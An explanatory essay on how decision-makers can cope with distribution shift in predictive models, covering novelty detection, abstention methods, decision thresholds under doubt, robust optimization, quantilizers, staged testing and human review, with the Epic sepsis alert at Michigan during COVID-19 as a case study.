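The most obvious precaution is to decline to predict when an input looks unlike the training data, or to pass the case to a person. This requires a novelty detector, a program that scores how unfamiliar each input is and flags those above a threshold. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, list four families of detectors. Some flag inputs for which a classifier's highest probability for any answer is low. Density methods flag inputs from regions where training data are rare, and distance methods flag those far from the training examples. Reconstruction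 methods compress each input and rebuild it, assuming that the result will differ for familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

Many out-of-distribution detectors use the confidence or internal features of a classifier trained for another task. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this is a basic mistake. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns features that separate cats from dogs, and an airplane may share some of them. The classifier can then be confident that the airplane is a dog. A blurry picture that could be either animal gets low confidence, even though the training data included many like it.

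In one of their tests, Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used a distance method to detect dogs. Given one familiar picture and one picture of a dog, the method rated the dog as less familiar only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The network wasn't trained to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped. In tests on larger networks, measuring distance with only the most useful features improved detection by over 10 percentage points on average. But the researchers needed examples of the new images to find those features, and the best features for one kind of new image made detection of other kinds worse.

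Even a perfect novelty detector would miss a pure concept shift, because the inputs look the same as before.

### When novelty detection can work

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that if familiar and new inputs can overlap, a detector trained only on familiar inputs cannot in general be guaranteed to approach the best possible performance whatever the new inputs turn out to be. Suppose a third species of fish can have the same length as one of the two in the training data. Whether a detector should flag a fish of that length depends on how common the third species is, and the training data contain no information about that.

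Detection can be impossible even if the two groups never overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri prove this without restricting the rules a detector can use. An unknown species could fall in any gap between the lengths in the training data, so a detector that must catch every possible species would have to reject every length in those gaps. It would then also reject almost every familiar fish, because few have exactly the same length as one in the training data.

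The developer can solve the problem if she knows how far apart the groups are. If every new species differs in length from every familiar fish by more than 1 centimetre, she can accept any fish within 1 centimetre of a training example. She will never accept a new species, and with enough examples she will accept nearly all the familiar fish. She also needs a limit on the range of familiar lengths to know in advance how many examples are enough. Garov and Chaudhuri show that a known limit on how abruptly the frequency of inputs can vary also works, provided the groups don't overlap.

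Fang and colleagues suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data and the standard tests have helpful properties like these. That is encouraging for tasks such as spotting cartoons among photographs, but they conclude that nobody should expect a single detector to work everywhere.

### Abstention with a guarantee

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, guarantee few errors on arbitrary new inputs without knowing how far they lie from the old ones. Their method, Rejectron, needs labelled old cases and a batch of unlabelled new ones:

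1. It trains a classifier on the old cases.
2. It looks for another rule that agrees with the classifier on every old case but disagrees with it on many new ones.
3. It rejects every input on which the two disagree, then looks for another such rule among the inputs that remain.
4. It stops when no rule disagrees on more than a small share of the new cases.

This works because the correct rule is one of the candidates. If the classifier were still wrong on many of the remaining new cases, the correct rule would disagree with it on those cases, and the method would not have stopped. The method also never rejects a training case, so it will reject few future cases of the old kind.

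The guarantee can require a lot of data. For rules as simple as "yes between two cutoffs and no elsewhere", the paper's formula with 100,000 old and 100,000 new cases gives a limit of about 9% on the share of new cases that the classifier accepts and gets wrong. It would reject at most 4.5% of the old kind. (Both limits hold with 95% confidence, and actual results may be much better.)

The method has no fixed limit on how many new cases it rejects. If the new inputs are completely different from the old ones, it may have to reject them all. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that this can be unfair, because the method may reject the cases of people whom the training data left out. They advise against using it to classify faces by gender, for example, and recommend collecting more diverse data instead.

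The guarantee also assumes that the correct rule is the same in both environments. Lung scans of patients with a new disease can meet this condition if doctors would have called the same scans abnormal before the disease appeared. Loan applications after a crash don't meet it, because applicants who would have repaid before the crash now default.

Sometimes a user only wants to know whether to trust a classifier on a new dataset as a whole. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that this problem is equivalent to rejecting single cases for methods that must work with any training distribution.

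Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, extend the approach to sequences of actions. Their system learns from an expert's actions in the old environment. For the new environment, it has a record of the situations the expert passed through, but not of what the expert did there. It compares its planned actions with those of several "validators", other policies that match everything the expert did in the old environment, and stops as soon as one of them would act differently. With 99 well-chosen validators, the system would act differently from the expert before stopping in at most about 1% of the observed sequences, however long they are.

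The guarantee covers only losses incurred before the system stops. It suits a car that can pull over in a blizzard, but not one that would stop in the middle of a tunnel, where stopping is itself dangerous.

### How much doubt a decision can bear

Whether to abstain depends on the stakes as well as the predictor. Suppose an action gains 1 if a prediction is right and loses 50 if it is wrong. If the chance of being right is p, the action is worth p − 50(1 − p) = 51p − 50 on average. This is positive only if p is above 50/51, or about 98%. If a stated confidence of 99% is accurate, the action is worth 0.49 on average, so it is worth taking.

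Now suppose there is a 3% chance that calibration has failed, and that in this case the prediction is right only half the time. The effective confidence is 0.97 × 99% + 0.03 × 50% = 97.5%. The action is then worth −0.26, so it is better to abstain. The break-even suspicion is about 2%, and it depends heavily on the size of the possible loss:

| Loss if wrong | Confidence needed | Break-even suspicion |
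|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83.3% | 32% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 17% |
| 50 | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| 90 | 98.9% | 0.2% |

The break-even suspicion also depends on how accurate the predictor would be after a failure. With a loss of 50, it rises to about 5% if accuracy would be 80%, and falls to about 1% if the predictor would always be wrong.

No self-check can certify the suspicion either. But the user only needs to know whether it is above or below 2% to decide. The lender can decide without knowing whether the chance that the collapse has broken his model is 20% or 60%, because both are above 2%. A mistake near the threshold does little harm. At a suspicion of 2.2%, for example, acting loses only 0.06 on average.

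A delay in outcomes can by itself raise the suspicion of a change above the threshold. With a hazard rate of 0.1% a day, the chance that a change has happened since the latest outcomes passes 2% when those outcomes are about 20 days old. Someone who always waits a month for outcomes should therefore refuse this action even when nothing unusual has happened.

### Acting on a range of probabilities

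Sometimes the evidence doesn't show whether the suspicion is above or below the threshold. Suppose a forecaster can only say that it is between 0.5% and 5%. The action is then worth between +0.37 and −0.76. Like Weatherson's modest forecaster, she has a set of probability distributions and updates each one by conditioning, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes.

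*Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several rules for choosing with such a set. To see how the rules differ, suppose the forecaster can also pay a fee of 0.01 to take the action at half the stakes. This option is worth between +0.17 and −0.39.

| Rule | Which options it allows | Full stakes | Half stakes | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | The one with the best worst case | No | No | Yes |
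| Maximax | The one with the best best case | Yes | No | No |
| E-admissibility | Any that is best under some distribution in the set | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximality | Any that no other option beats under every distribution | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The forum post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* presents maximality as a natural extension of maximizing expected value, but it does not help her choose here. The maximin rule, which the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler formalized in 1989, always gives an answer, though sometimes one that is too cautious.

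A lending example illustrates the philosopher Adam Elga's objection to imprecise probabilities. Suppose a lender thinks the chance of a wet summer is somewhere between 10% and 90%. A loan to an umbrella maker gains 15 if the summer is wet and loses 10 if it is dry, and a loan to an ice cream maker does the opposite. Each loan has a worst-case expected value of −7.5. If the lender applies maximin to each loan separately, he refuses both, although together they would gain 5 whatever the weather. He can avoid this by considering them together, but a large bank can't consider all its decisions together.

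### Preparing for the worst environment

Distributionally robust optimization applies the maximin idea to whole environments. The user chooses a set of possible environments, often all those within a certain distance of the old data, and picks the policy with the best worst-case performance across that set.

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants, half of them with secure jobs. He gains 10 from each loan that a borrower repays and loses 50 on each default. In the old economy, 96% of the secure applicants and 84% of the others repay. He thinks these rates would be 92% and 68% in a recession, and 70% and 30% in a crash. These are his expected profits:

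| Policy | Old economy | Recession | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lend to everyone | 400 | −200 | −2,000 |
| Lend only to secure applicants | 380 | 260 | −400 |
| Lend to nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If his set contains the old economy and the recession, he should lend only to the secure applicants, which costs him just 20 if the economy hasn't changed. If he adds the crash, he should lend to nobody and give up 380. The rule doesn't depend on how likely the crash is, so adding even a one-in-a-million disaster to the set would stop him from lending. If he leaves out a disaster that then happens, the rule gives him no protection against it.

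A method designed for changing conditions may also do no better than ordinary training. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* studied models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in intensive care. A model trained on patients from 2008–2010 did worse on patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 patients, it missed one more of the 11 with sepsis and raised seven more false alarms. One remedy was to train on data up to 2016. A representative adaptation method, given 1,500 unlabelled recent cases as well as the labelled data, missed about as many patients with sepsis as ordinary training on the labelled data alone.

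### Staying close to familiar actions

A user can also limit how far a predictor's advice takes her from what people normally do. Suppose chemists' usual choices of molecule lead to an unforeseen accident once in 1,000 times. A program could choose at random from the top-scoring 10% of those usual choices, instead of making the molecule with the highest predicted score. No molecule is then more than ten times as likely to be chosen as before, so the accident rate can't exceed 1 in 100, however bad the predictions are. AI safety researchers call this kind of rule a quantilizer.

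*AISC team report*, on "soft optimization", explains that an ideal Bayesian would not need to limit optimization in this way, because she would already have allowed for the optimizer's curse. In practice, it is difficult to specify the right prior and too hard to compute the updates.

The restriction makes the program pass up molecules that really are exceptional. It also depends on the usual choices being as safe as they were, so it protects against shift caused by optimization but not against an external change. After a collapse, for example, approving the usual loans may be the wrong thing to do.

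### Small reversible steps

The options so far reduce losses, but most of them don't tell the user whether the predictor still works. Acting on a small scale can do both. Suppose the action that gains 1 or loses 50 is available 1,000 times, outcomes arrive quickly, and the user thinks there is a 3% chance that the predictor has stopped working. If the user takes all 1,000 actions at once, they gain about 490 if the predictor still works and lose about 24,500 if it doesn't, for an expected value of about −260.

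If she instead takes 20 actions first, she loses about 5 on average. She then continues only if at most three of the 20 predictions were wrong. A working predictor almost always passes this test, while one that is right half the time passes about once in 800 attempts. Her total expected gain is about 460, compared with zero if she had refused every action.

This works only if she can bear a single loss, the first 20 cases resemble the rest, and the environment doesn't change again halfway through. It doesn't work for a decision she can make only once. If outcomes take a year, the main drawback is the delay. A comment on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* recommends a similar policy for an AI that is unsure what its goal should be, keeping every candidate goal achievable while it gathers evidence.

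Sometimes a model can be tested in a new setting before anyone acts on its predictions. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) suggests that hospitals first run the model "silently", recording its predictions without showing them to clinicians. The hospital can then compare the predictions with what happened. Meanwhile, patients don't get any benefit the model might have brought.

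### Asking someone else

A reviewer who has seen no outcomes from the new environment can't certify the predictor either, but she can help if her errors differ from the predictor's. Suppose the effective confidence in a yes-or-no prediction is 97.5%, just too low for the action that could lose 50, and the reviewer, who is right 90% of the time, agrees with the prediction. If her errors are independent of the predictor's, the confidence rises to 99.7%, which is high enough to act, even though she is less accurate than the predictor. The confidence stays at 97.5% if she makes the same errors as the predictor.

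Asking the reviewer takes time, and she would disagree with the predictor in about 12% of cases, most of which it had got right. Her 90% record may also come from the old environment. A better choice is someone who has already seen some outcomes in the new environment, or who can check information the predictor lacks, such as a loan officer who phones the applicant's employer.

Reviewers can also lose their independence by relying on the predictor. Finlayson and colleagues describe radiologists who became worse at spotting disease in mammograms because they depended too much on a computer's suggestions.

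### The sepsis alert at Michigan

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital paused a widely used sepsis alert made by the software company Epic Systems because nurses reported too many alerts. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier. The model behind the alert gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes the score as the percentage chance of developing sepsis within six hours and gives the hospital's alert threshold as 6.

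Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee that made the decision, describe the extra alerts as spurious. They write that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would make this a concept shift. COVID-19 also causes fever, so a given temperature no longer indicated the same risk of bacterial sepsis.

A later study confirms the rise in alerts but does not establish its cause. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the weeks before and after each hospital system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so they had 35% fewer patients, and those who remained were sicker on average. The drop in patients could by itself have raised the share to at most 14%, even if none of the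 absent patients would have set off an alert. The total number of alerts also rose, by 43%. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because many COVID-19 patients were severely ill, but the study did not measure the model's accuracy.

The committee could act without settling this, because even accurate alerts can be disruptive when nurses have no time to respond, and the hospital could turn the system back on later. The nurses' reports were useful because nurses could examine the patients, while the model had only its usual inputs.

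Switching off this alert probably did little harm, since it had worked poorly before the pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked it against outcomes from 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan. The US health institute NHLBI reports that the alert missed 67% of sepsis cases while flagging 18% of all hospitalizations. About 12% of the flagged hospitalizations therefore involved sepsis, compared with 7% overall. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that across outside studies, the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it about 65% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% Epic had reported.

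A hospital that switched off a good sepsis alert at every sign of change would also risk patients' lives. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found that sepsis alerts in emergency departments were associated with a 19% lower risk of death, though the association may not be entirely causal.

Epic has since released a new version, which hospitals can adjust using their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four health systems and found it did better than the original at all of them. But catching 60% of sepsis cases would require an alert threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. The researchers could find these thresholds only because they had the patients' outcomes, and they advise every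 hospital that uses the model to check it on its own patients.
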